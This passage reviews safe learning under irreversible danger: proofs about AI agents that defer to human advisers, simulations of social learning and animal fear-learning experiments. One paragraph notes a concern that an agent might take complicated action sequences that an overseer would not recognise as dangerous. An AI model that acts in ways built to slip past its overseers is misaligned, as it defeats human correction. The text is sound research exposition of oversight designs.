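In April 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen published a simpler design with stronger guarantees in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as a large negative number, −L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. The possibility of −L makes it cautious even though it plans by expected reward, with no separate search for the worst case.

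The agent hands control to an adviser whenever it predicts that its own best plan has a value of −1 or below. It also does so at random, with probability 1/t^(1/3) at step t, for runs of steps that slowly get longer. It can have several advisers, and over T steps, the number on which it does noticeably worse than the best of them grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 of the first million steps. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent eventually catches up with a single adviser, not how quickly. Both comparisons start from the agent's current situation, so neither counts what the agent lost in getting there.

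The safety result is again about new events. The agent does not trigger an event that a short program could recognise unless an adviser has already triggered it. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, the new bound does not get worse as the environment becomes more complicated.

The advisers eventually become rarely needed, but this takes a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule would, by the millionth step, put the advisers in charge for runs of about 230 steps, separated by about 100 steps of independence. They would then still be in charge about 70% of the time, falling to about 4% by step 10^12. Another schedule might do better in practice, but the proof covers only this one.

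### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

All these agents keep a probability for every hypothesis, which is infeasible in most realistic environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't need these probabilities. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the adviser, who shows what they would do. The payoff of each action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the agent's probability of surviving the whole period.

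Multiplying the survival probabilities of each round makes the goal much stricter than in ordinary learning theory. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, an agent must keep its average risk to about one in 100,000 per round. Regret here is the adviser's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret, not just average regret per round, to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows, and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in life we find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

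An assumption called local generalization lets the agent avoid asking every time. If the adviser's action was safe in one situation, it is assumed to be nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, each situation is described by n numbers, so any two situations have a distance between them. Using the adviser's answer for situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of survival by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. If L is 2 and two mushrooms are 0.01 apart, a forager who treats one like the other lowers their chance of survival by at most two percentage points compared with asking again.

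The assumption alone does not make it safe for an agent to ask questions rarely. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by a single number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section. Both actions are safe at the borders, so knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the right action in the next. An agent that asks far fewer questions than there are sections must guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

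With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, each wrong guess carries only a 1-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe on average. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions still guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving all those guesses is roughly one in 80,000, while the adviser is certain to survive. As T grows, the regret of any algorithm whose questions become rare approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the algorithm knows L and all the situations in advance.

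Limiting how complicated the adviser's policy can be avoids this problem. In the example, the right action can switch back and forth any number of times. If the adviser instead follows a simple rule, such as eating every mushroom whose cap is narrower than some width, a few answers settle most cases. Learning theorists measure this complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the permitted rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. The rule about cap width has a VC dimension of 1. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result for a known class of policies with a finite VC dimension, provided that situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the situations freely.

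Their algorithm has two parts. In the first, the agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the adviser at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that gave a different answer. In the second, before taking the action proposed by the first part, the agent finds the most similar situation in which the adviser chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the adviser. A forager about to eat a white mushroom would compare it with the most similar mushroom the adviser ate, ignoring any that the adviser left alone.

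The learning part limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits the harm from each one, because the agent only takes a wrong action in a situation close to one where that action was right. Together they bring both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question down to zero as T grows. The agent never observes a payoff, so the same run is safe for every pattern of dangers that fits the assumption.

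### From survival to reward without resets

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a single life and irreversible actions can earn high reward as well as survive, while asking for help less and less often. A year later, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can. They measure regret by starting the agent and the adviser in the same state and letting each act separately. An agent that enters hell while the adviser goes to heaven therefore adds to its regret in every later round.

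The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through three reductions.

1. Start with an algorithm that predicts the adviser's actions and sees the right answer after every round. Show it the answer only in randomly chosen rounds. If it sees k answers in T rounds, its total number of errors is at most T/k times what it would make in k rounds with full answers.
2. Add the check for unfamiliar situations, with a distance threshold ε. Each error now costs at most L × ε in safety, so the total risk is at most L × ε times the number of errors.
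3. Leave the algorithm as it is, and prove that its regret in reward is at most about T times its regret in safety. If the regret in safety goes to zero, the average loss of reward per round does too.

The third step is surprising because an agent can usually avoid death without earning much reward. It works because the guarantee from the second step holds for every admissible payoff function at once, including ones that have nothing to do with death. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that track how likely the agent is to end up in any given set of states. An agent with almost no regret under all of these payoffs must visit each set of states with nearly the same probability as the adviser, so it earns nearly the same reward.

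They know of only two earlier papers, one of them Kosoy's, that bound how much reward a learner loses when it has outside help but no resets. Both assume a finite number of states, so a patient learner could eventually ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many states.

Having infinitely many states increases both the regret and the number of questions, and the increase is larger when n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, is larger. Over T rounds, both grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), apart from constants and logarithms. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, so a million rounds allow for about 32,000 questions, or 3%. For n = 10 it is 21/22, which allows for about 530,000, or 53%. To bring the share down to 1%, the agent needs 100 million rounds if n is 1 and 10^44 if n is 10. The number of questions rises with n because there is more space to cover.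 If the agent asks at points 0.1 apart, it needs about ten questions to cover a line of length 1, but about ten billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so for a robot or a car the current bound allows the agent to ask the adviser almost every time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting it with a set of recorded examples, so that its questions would not have to cover the whole space.

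### What each agent has to assume

| Agent | Adviser | Number of states | Knowledge needed at the start | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating learner (2019) | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | Finite | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Feasible for a short list |
| Mentee | Any quality, but safe enough to explore on the agent's behalf | Infinite | Prior over environments and advisers | Approximated in a small grid |
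| Pessimistic agent (2020) | Any quality for the reward result, safe for the safety result | Infinite | Prior over environments and advisers | Feasible only for very simple sets of models |
| Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) | One or more, all of them safe | Infinite | Prior over environments | Not computable in its most general form |
| Agent that asks when a situation is unfamiliar (2024 and 2025) | Any quality, but the agent only matches it | Infinite | No prior, but a known class of policies and a measure of distance | Computable but expensive |

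The last agent, from Plaut and colleagues, needs no prior, but it does need information about how similar two situations are. It is also guaranteed only to perform nearly as well as its adviser, while Kosoy's learner can end up near the best possible policy even with a mediocre adviser.

### Mistaken and slow advisers

Suppose the adviser in the two-action example slips and takes the wrong action 1% of the time. If the adviser is infallible under all the learner's hypotheses, the learner delegates once and lands in the trap with probability 1%, for an expected loss of 10 points out of 1,000. If the hypotheses correctly allow for slips, the adviser might take either action in either world, so both actions pass Kosoy's check and the learner never delegates. It acts on whichever hypothesis it draws, for an expected loss of 500 points, the same as without an adviser. The theorem does not cover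 this case because the adviser breaks the first condition, but real advisers slip. A practical version would probably have to account for how often the adviser takes an action, not only whether it ever might.

The guarantees proved by Plaut and colleagues hold only in a formal sense when the adviser makes mistakes. An adviser who survives each round with probability 0.9999 has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 rounds, and an agent that matches this meets the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues conclude that the adviser must be safe almost all of the time over the whole period, and that where no such adviser exists it may be better not to build the system. More advisers don't necessarily help. The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids only what all its advisers avoid, so if a reckless adviser is added, the agent no longer avoids the risks that adviser takes.

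Unlike these advisers, people who block a game-playing program's bad moves or correct a robot have to recognise a danger when it comes up. Cohen and colleagues would prefer an overseer who blocks actions, where one can be trusted, because blocking interferes least with the agent. But they worry about sequences of actions that are so complicated a person would never carry them out, and that an overseer would not recognise as dangerous.

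These models also all assume that the adviser responds within the round. A forager can put the mushroom down and wait for an answer, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a backup driver takes to react, and by then the situation has changed. If answers come late, the agent must already know something safe to do while it waits, and the proofs do not supply that knowledge. They limit the total number of questions but not how many the agent asks at once, and they do not ensure that the adviser is still paying attention when a question comes after months of silence.

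### Situations that only look alike

For an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations, the worst error is to mistake an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would place two very different cases close together. They respond that a better description would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the description itself.

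The difficulty remains in another form. If a harmless mushroom and a deadly one differ only in smell, and the description leaves out smell, the distance between them is zero and no value of L makes the assumption true. An agent that overestimates distances asks too many questions. Underestimating them is a worse error, because the agent then acts when it should have asked. The proof requires perfect distances, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector.

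High dimension makes this worse. For a million rounds, the threshold in the theorem is 0.001 when n is 1, but about 0.28 when n is 10. The agent then has to treat quite distant situations as familiar, or it would never stop asking. The assumption that similar situations call for similar actions has to hold over those distances too.

The agents with priors also have this problem in another form, because each must give the true world a nonzero probability from the start. A forager sees no reason to ask about white mushrooms if they are harmless under every hypothesis it considers.

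In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the adviser is also the agent's only source of knowledge about danger. A person who gets badly ill from spoiled food but recovers is usually more careful afterwards, whereas the agent in this model would learn nothing from the illness. Plaut and colleagues leave open how a cautious learner without an adviser might learn from such narrow escapes.

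## Simulations of social learning in dangerous environments

Unlike the theorems about advisers, simulations of social learning don't require anyone to know already what is safe. Simple agents face a set of options and learn about them alone or from one another, and those that do better leave more offspring. Researchers can see which ways of learning spread and, in some simulations, how many agents die.

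Much of this work starts from the costly-information argument of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture with mathematical models. Learning by trial and error takes time and energy and can expose the learner to serious harm. A novice who copies an experienced forager benefits from the forager's trials without running the same risks, so copying should be most useful where trials are most dangerous. The rate of environmental change also matters, because what others know is out of date when the environment changes quickly, and inherited tendencies are enough without learning when it hardly changes.

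### Copying can spread without raising average fitness

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, gives the example of rats, which readily try new foods. This has helped them spread over much of the world, but they sometimes eat poison. A rat that copied an elder's diet would eat poison less often but miss out on new foods.

In the model, the environment is always in one of two states, and each state has one right behaviour. Suppose that fitness, a measure of reproductive success, is 2 for an animal that does the right thing and 0 for one that does the wrong thing. In each generation there is a 20% chance of a disturbance, after which both states are equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the search costs them 0.5 in time or risk, which leaves them with 1.5. Copiers pay nothing and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation.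 The formulas then give these values:

| Share of copiers | Fitness of copiers | Fitness of individual learners | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Almost 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy checked the environment only a generation ago. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy each other, and their information may be many generations old. Selection favours copying until 75% of the population copies. At that point copiers do no better than individual learners, and average fitness is back to 1.5, its value before copying appeared. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox. Average fitness is higher before copying reaches 75%, but copying keeps spreading because each new copier still gains by it.

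More danger makes the problem worse. If individual learning reduces fitness by 0.9 instead of 0.5, copying spreads to about 97% of the population, and fitness settles at 1.1. Only about 56% of the animals then behave correctly, which is barely better than chance. Dangerous trials therefore favour copying, as the costly-information argument claims, but they also leave very few individuals to find out when the world has changed.

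### Selective copying and improvement

Rogers listed what the model leaves out. Successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, copiers do not prefer useful behaviours, nobody improves what they have copied, and nobody chooses between copying and learning alone based on the quality of the available information. Most replies to the paradox add one of these missing features. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, a 2024 review, uses the paradox to illustrate oversimplified agents, since each agent either only learns alone or only imitates.

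*When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022) makes the model more realistic by adding age groups, but the paradox remains. As the table shows, copiers and individual learners have the same fitness at equilibrium, so culture can raise average fitness only by reducing the fitness that individual learners lose to learning or by making their learning more accurate. For example, if a forager's copied knowledge of mushrooms reduced that loss from 0.5 to 0.3, individual learners would have a fitness of 1.7.

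Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed "critical social learning", in which individuals copy first and try things for themselves only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. This strategy outcompetes both pure copying and pure individual learning. However, a forager who copies a fatal mistake, such as eating a deadly mushroom, does not survive to correct it.

Culture can also improve over time, as each generation adds to what it has copied. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that this is rare in nature. Most animal culture consists of behaviours that individuals can and do learn by themselves.

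Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, compared far more ways of copying than earlier theory had. They offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy and received 104 entries. Agents using these strategies could learn 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating revealed the true payoff of one random new behaviour, observing gave error-prone information about what another agent was doing, and exploiting meant performing a known behaviour. Only exploiting earned a payoff, so an agent that innovated or observed gave up the chance to earn in that round.

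The best entries learned almost entirely by observing, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. The winner, called discountmachine, hardly ever innovated, and it weighted information by how long ago it had acquired it. Copying worked well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers tended to see the better options. Successful entries also spent little time learning, and they learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped.

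Every agent in the tournament had a 1-in-50 chance of dying in each round whatever it did, so no behaviour was more dangerous than another. In a world with dangerous behaviours, observers would probably still benefit from seeing mostly good options, but they wouldn't find out what was wrong with the others. Copying errors would also matter more, since an agent in the tournament that learned the wrong behaviour lost at most some payoff, whereas a forager who misremembers which mushroom a neighbour ate may die.

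In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) let a program discover its own copying strategy. Groups of 100 agents searched for good solutions to a puzzle, and each could see the solutions and scores of three others. During training, the agents first learned to copy the most common solution and then the best one. Later they copied only when another agent was doing better, and otherwise searched at random. This final strategy averaged 83 points, against 78 for the best of 12 standard strategies.

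It also maintains the supply of new information, which runs short in Rogers' model. But an agent whose search fails in this puzzle loses only points. If some options were deadly, the same strategy would make the most successful agents choose among the options at random.

Being selective about whom to copy also has a limit. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) models agents that prefer to copy those who resemble them. The accuracy of their shared knowledge rises only to a ceiling, and selection can keep favouring copiers even after more copying stops improving that accuracy.

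### A simulation in which choices can kill

*Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) simulates 100 agents that repeatedly choose among ten options, which could stand for foods or places to feed. Each option gives a whole-number reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven options are dangerous, and choosing a dangerous one kills the agent half of the time. Otherwise the agent survives and collects the reward, so a deadly option can look attractive. Rewards stay fixed in some runs and change slowly or quickly in others.

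An agent keeps an estimate of what each option is worth. All estimates start at 10, and after each choice the agent moves the estimate 30% of the way towards the reward it received. It then mostly chooses options with high estimates. The agents can have one of four learning strategies:

- Asocial learners use only their own trials.
- Observational learners also watch one randomly chosen agent at each step and learn from its result as if it were their own.
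- Parental learners start life with the estimates their parent had when they were born.
- Advanced social learners do both, so they combine horizontal and vertical transmission.

An observer treats a death as a reward of −1,000, so seeing one death lowers its estimate of an option's value from 10 to −293. The observer will then almost never choose that option.

The agents can also inherit preferences, called preparedness. Each agent has ten genes, and each gene makes one option more or less attractive from birth. These preferences start at zero and change by mutation. Because the agent adds them to its learned estimates, a strong inherited preference can override what it has learned.

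At every step, 2% of the agents die of other causes. The survivors reproduce to replace all the dead, and those that have collected the most reward are the most likely to reproduce. Every simulation starts with an asocial population and runs for 50,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the main simulations 100 times.

### The dead cannot warn their offspring

With seven dangerous options and no inherited knowledge, a newborn chooses at random and has a 35% chance of dying on its first choice. Observational learners face the same risk because they must choose before seeing anything.

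Parental learners start much better off because they in effect inherit a safe policy. If a parent has settled on a safe option that yields a reward of 18, and its estimates for the other nine options are still at 10, its offspring will choose one of those nine only about 0.3% of the time.

But it cannot pass on a warning that an option is fatal, because an agent would have to die to learn this from its own experience. Any living parent has either never tried the option or survived it, and a survivor may even pass on a higher estimate of the option's value. If a parent survives one try of a deadly option that pays 18, its estimate for that option rises from 10 to 12.4. Offspring that inherit this estimate, with all others at 10, have a 55% chance of choosing the deadly option first.

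Knowledge of a deadly option can reach later generations only if another agent sees the death, learns from it, and lives long enough to have offspring. Lindström and colleagues use this to explain why advanced social learners, unlike purely parental learners, can learn about deadly options by watching others die and pass that knowledge to their offspring at birth. Real animals can sometimes learn about a danger without seeing a death, as when a monkey learns to fear snakes from another monkey's fright.

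The results without inherited preferences fit this explanation. In dangerous worlds with changing rewards, advanced social learning took over. With fixed rewards, parental learning also succeeded, and one of the two strategies usually dominated each run. While rewards stay fixed, offspring can keep choosing whatever worked for their parents. When that option stops being rewarding, they have to try others, and purely parental learners don't know which of those are deadly.

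This also explains why Rogers' paradox doesn't arise in the same way here. Every agent, including those that copy, keeps learning from its own choices, so the population never runs out of individuals who test the environment, although agents die from these tests.

### Survival at the cost of food

When Lindström and colleagues let inherited preferences evolve, the preferences became common in dangerous worlds, even among social learners. These preferences sharply reduced deaths from dangerous options but also reduced the reward agents collected, because agents kept choosing the same few options even after others had become better.

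As the number of dangerous options rose, agents evolved stronger likings for particular options. When seven of ten options can kill, a strong liking for one of the three safe ones may protect an agent more efficiently than a separate dislike of each deadly one. Inherited dislikes were about equally strong at every level of danger. They appeared even in worlds with no danger, which the researchers attribute to a process like random drift.

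The effect of these preferences depended on how else the agents could learn about danger. Lindström and colleagues tested this in populations where everyone used the same strategy. Asocial learners generally benefited, since they could inherit a dislike of a deadly option but could not learn one. Advanced social learners lost the most reward, because they could already get the same information from witnesses and parents. When rewards changed and danger was less than extreme, inherited preferences mostly made these learners less flexible.

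In all these runs, the same options stayed dangerous. In other simulations, the dangerous option changed with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per step. There, advanced social learning clearly dominated, and inherited preferences contributed little. An old preference can lead an agent to an option that has since become deadly, but an agent that sees another die there learns about the new danger from that single death.

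This is good evidence for social learning, but only under mild conditions. The simulations had just one dangerous option, because populations collapsed with more than one. The danger also moved rarely, so parents' knowledge was usually still correct. Causes other than the danger kill 2% of agents at each step, so an average life lasts at most about 50 steps, and a danger typically stayed the same for around 20 lifetimes.

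### Unlearning a needless fear

Watching others can also show an agent that something it avoids is harmless. Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022), in *Predator or provider?*, simulated 500 animals that repeatedly met humans who were dangerous, harmless or generous with food. An animal that fled learned nothing about the human. Fast learners gave 90% of the weight to their latest encounter, so one bad encounter raised their probability of fleeing from 50% to 95%, and a second raised it to 99.5%.

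After 100 encounters, the share of dangerous humans dropped from 80% to 20%. Fast learners without social information kept fleeing almost every time, an example of what psychologists call the hot stove effect. Fast learners that could watch others soon stayed more often, because they saw other animals stay and come to no harm.

Animals in this model could not die, and dangerous humans only reduced their energy. If the threat had been fatal, fleeing too often might have been worth the lost food. The model also illustrates how social information can spread false alarms. In a further simulation, animals that could tell humans apart gave alarm signals when they fled, which helped others learn whom to avoid. But these animals had to start with no tendency to flee from strangers, because otherwise they would have raised the alarm about harmless people too.

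### When demonstrators have the same limits as the learner

In Lindström and colleagues' simulation, an observer sees exactly what another agent chose and what happened to it. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, asks what happens when every member of a population perceives the world poorly. Learners in such a population need more help from others, who have less to teach them.

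The agents forage for mushrooms. A mushroom has between two and six features, each with two possible values, such as a red or brown cap, so there are up to 64 kinds. A fixed rule determines which kinds are edible, for instance those with a red cap and no spots. On each trial an agent perceives only some of the features, and its capacity is the average number it perceives. It then eats the mushroom or discards it.

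An agent starts with 5 points of fitness, can have at most 10, and dies when its fitness falls below zero. An edible mushroom adds a point, a poisonous one removes a point, and every trial removes 0.01. The danger is therefore cumulative. Five poisonous mushrooms in a row kill a new agent, but a single one kills only an agent that is already weak. An agent that discards every mushroom also starves after about 500 trials.

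Taylor-Davies placed two newcomers, one that could learn socially and one that could not, in a population of 100 individual learners and compared how long they lived. The benefit of social learning followed an inverted U as capacity increased. At very low capacity, the others knew too little to be worth copying, while at high capacity newcomers could learn the rule well enough by themselves. Social learning helped most in between, where others were fairly reliable and the problem was still hard. When learning strategies could evolve over 10,000 trials, selection for social learning followed much the same pattern.

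The harm from bad information depended on how agents used it. Some copied another agent's choice to eat or discard, so a wrong choice harmed them only on that trial. Others used another agent's best guess to update their own beliefs about the rule, and a wrong guess could mislead them on later trials too. With two or three features and low capacity, these agents died sooner than if they had ignored everyone else. But if too many agents copied choices, too few were left to supply independent information, much as in Rogers' model.

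Capacity also affected which copying strategy worked better. In worlds with four features, copying the fittest agent worked better when capacity was low, and copying the majority worked better when it was high. When most agents know little, a learner can use fitness to find the few that got lucky and learned more. When most agents know a fair amount, following the majority cancels out individual errors.

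Copying the majority can be much more or much less accurate than copying a random agent. If 199 agents judge a mushroom independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.8% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 8% of the time, so copying a random agent is much safer. Taylor-Davies likewise found that at low capacity, copying at random gave more accurate information than copying the majority. When capacity itself evolved upwards, agents that copied the fittest spread first, and agents that copied the majority then overtook them.

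These agents could always tell who was fittest and what the majority thought. They inherited a learning strategy but no knowledge from their parents, so the simulation doesn't cover warnings passed from one generation to the next.

### Artificial learners that follow an expert

Other simulations give the learner a demonstrator who already knows the task. An early example is *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), from the AI company DeepMind. Its agents moved through a simulated landscape, where they earned a point for each coloured sphere they entered in the right order and lost a point for entering a wrong one. They were not told the order, and with five spheres a random guess is right one time in 12. An expert that knew the order was present for part of the time and then disappeared.

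On a simple version of the task, the agents first wandered, then learned to follow the expert, and then to remember the route after the expert had gone. Eventually they learned to find the order by testing and no longer needed the expert. The researchers did not see this testing in agents that had not learned socially first. Agents trained on increasingly difficult landscapes could follow a recorded human player through an unfamiliar one and repeat the route alone. Each task had two equally good directions, and the agents kept to the one they had seen, which is evidence that they learned it from the demonstrator.

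Nothing in the landscape could kill an agent. The agents also had to learn by trial and error how to follow. In the most varied training, social learning took around 100 hours to emerge. An agent in a dangerous world would have to survive this period before following could protect it.

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) studied what a learner can pick up from an expert without trying to work out what the expert knows or wants. Each learner searched for rewards on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, ten times with an expert present and ten times alone. Some learners were drawn towards where they had last seen the expert, and others gave extra value to any move they saw it make.

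Each of these methods had a model-free and a model-based version. Model-free learners stored only an estimate of how good each move was. Model-based learners also learned where each move led, and used this to simulate moves without making them.

While the expert was present, all social learners did better than the best individual learner. After the expert left, model-free learners that had followed it did worse than those that had never had an expert, because the followers had learned little beyond the expert's routes and had no map for planning new ones. Model-based followers kept improving and eventually overtook the learners that had given extra value to the expert's moves.

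The model-based social learners also developed maps more like the expert's than model-based learners that had trained alone did, especially near the rewards. The expert never communicated a map, but copying its moves took the learners to the same places, where they learned the layout from their own experience. This helped them adapt when the researchers swapped two of the rewards or moved the starting points.

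This environment contained no danger either. Agents lost one point for each step without a reward, and each search ended after at most 40 moves. If the grid had contained a cliff, an expert that avoided it would have kept its followers safe without teaching them where the cliff was, leaving them at risk later when they planned their own routes. Keßler and colleagues did not change the walls after the expert left, so they did not test whether the learners could cope with a new layout.

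### The effect of the assumptions

The simulations differ widely in what a bad choice costs and in how reliable social information is.

| Simulation | Cost of a bad choice | Quality of social information |
|---|---|---|
| Rendell and colleagues | A lower payoff | Contains errors and costs a round |
| Lindström and colleagues | Death half of the time for a dangerous option | Free and exact |
| Goumas and colleagues | Lost energy | Free and exact in the main simulations |
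| Taylor-Davies | Lost fitness, and death if it falls below zero | Free, but only as accurate as the others' knowledge |
| *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* | One point | From an expert that knows the order |
| Keßler and colleagues | Up to 40 points in one search | From a trained expert, at no charge |

Lindström and colleagues describe their assumption of transmission without error or penalty as a best case for social learning. Rogers' formulas show how much such an assumption can matter. In the example where individual learning reduces fitness by 0.5, copiers spread to 75% of the population if copying loses none of the benefit, but to only 58% if it loses 20%. If it loses 40%, copying never spreads, because even the first copier has a fitness of 1.48, less than the 1.5 of individual learners.

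Errors about deaths are especially likely in nature. In the simulation, a witness always knows which option killed the other agent. But when a forager dies two days after eating five foods, others can't easily tell which one was responsible, and if nobody finds the body, they get no warning at all. Witnesses who blame the wrong food could pass on a false taboo. The simulation has no false warnings, so it cannot show how many a population could tolerate before it would do better to ignore warnings.

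The models also do not establish how much real individuals copy. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that people in several laboratory studies copied less than would have been best for them. A simulation can show that witnesses and parents together are enough to spread a warning under the stated rules, but observations are needed to establish whether animals or people spread warnings this way and how many lives it saves.

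A strategy can also succeed without being safe for the individual. Lindström and colleagues refill the population to 100 agents after every step, so a strategy can take over even if many of the agents using it die young.

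## Experiments with animals

Real animals have to rely on signs, such as a neighbour's alarm call or the smell of food on its breath, whereas the observers in Lindström and colleagues' simulation get exact information. Experimenters can control both the signs and the observer's earlier experience, and so find out which signs are enough to change an animal's behaviour.

### Learning what to fear

In 1980, Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared ten rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild with ten raised in laboratories. Most of the wild-reared monkeys feared real, toy and model snakes, while most of the others reacted only mildly, according to PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*. But laboratory-reared monkeys can learn the fear from others. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes a later experiment by Mineka's group in which six initially unafraid monkeys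 watched their parents react to snakes. Five became afraid, and their fear carried over to snake-like objects and new settings.

These results leave open whether monkeys can learn to fear every kind of object this way. Cook and Mineka tested this with edited videotapes in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989). They filmed two monkeys panicking at a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake in the picture with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers, so the monkeys on the screen behaved identically in both versions.

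The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys that had never encountered snakes or flowers. One group watched the snake version and the other the flower version, in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each monkey saw 144 one-minute scenes of models reacting with terror, and short scenes of the same models calmly reaching over wooden blocks. Before and after the sessions, Cook and Mineka put food behind a toy snake, flowers or a block, depending on the group. They timed how long the monkey took to reach over the object, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

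At first both groups reached quickly over everything. After the videos, the snake group hesitated significantly longer at the toy snakes than at the blocks and showed more distress. The flower group still reached over the flowers as readily as over the blocks. The flowers were brighter than the snakes, at least to human eyes, so they were not hard to notice. In an earlier experiment, monkeys had also learned about as fast when flowers signalled a reward as when snakes did.

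Cook and Mineka's second experiment tested whether seeing a terrified monkey makes an observer nervous about anything snake-like, whatever the other monkey is afraid of. All 20 observers saw the same amount of terror and saw both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group watched a monkey that was terrified of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and the other group watched the reverse. Only the first group learned a fear, and only of the crocodile. Their increase in hesitation was statistically significant, but their increase in distress narrowly missed the experiment's threshold for significance.

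The last test came only two to five days after the final video, although in earlier experiments learned snake fear had lasted at least three months. In the first experiment, Cook and Mineka also tested the monkeys in a second apparatus, where some of the differences fell just short of statistical significance. The terrified monkeys in the videos had all been filmed reacting to snakes. If monkeys react to snakes in a particular way, the videos may have looked more convincing with a reptile in them than with a flower.

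Still, the results are good evidence that these monkeys were ready to learn some fears and not others. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, attribute this to an evolved "fear module", a brain system that responds most readily to dangers from the evolutionary past. It is unclear which features would activate the module. The toys were neither slimy nor fast, and there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever hunted rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys may have treated the toy crocodile as a kind of snake.

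A tendency like this protects monkeys from pointless fears, since one panicking monkey can't teach the rest to avoid flowers. It would also make it harder for them to learn from a true warning about a dangerous flower.

### Teaching blackbirds a false enemy

Inherited tendencies limit blackbirds less strictly. Blackbirds mob predators, gathering round them and harassing them with loud calls. Curio, Ernst and Vieth (1978), in *The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing*, let captive blackbirds watch another blackbird that seemed to be mobbing a harmless bird of an unfamiliar species. The demonstrator was in fact reacting to an owl that the observer could not see. Afterwards the observers mobbed the harmless bird about as strongly as they would a real predator. *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978) reports that they kept mobbing it when no demonstrator was present.

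For comparison, Curio and his colleagues used a plastic bottle of similar size. Blackbirds learned to mob the bottle too, though less strongly than they mobbed the bird. The difference suggests that blackbirds inherit a readiness to see enemies in some shapes more than others. But this readiness affects only how strongly the birds learn, whereas the monkeys showed no significant fear of flowers.

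The false warning also spread. Each blackbird that had learned to mob the harmless bird could teach the next one, along a chain of at least six. Blackbirds already used to the harmless bird learned to mob it just as well, so their own uneventful experience with it did not protect them from the false warning.

Wild birds can learn even artificial signs of danger from each other. Szymkowiak (2024), in *Auditory risk recognition is socially transmitted across territory borders in wild birds*, found that wood warblers learned from birds in neighbouring territories to treat samples of punk rock as a sign of danger. Crows have learned from each other to scold people wearing a particular mask. Researchers had worn the mask while trapping crows, and five years later even some crows that had never been caught were scolding it (*The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*). The review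 *Social learning and culture in birds* notes that mobbing gives birds ample opportunity to pass on such knowledge. Mobbing is loud and public, and the enemy is usually in view.

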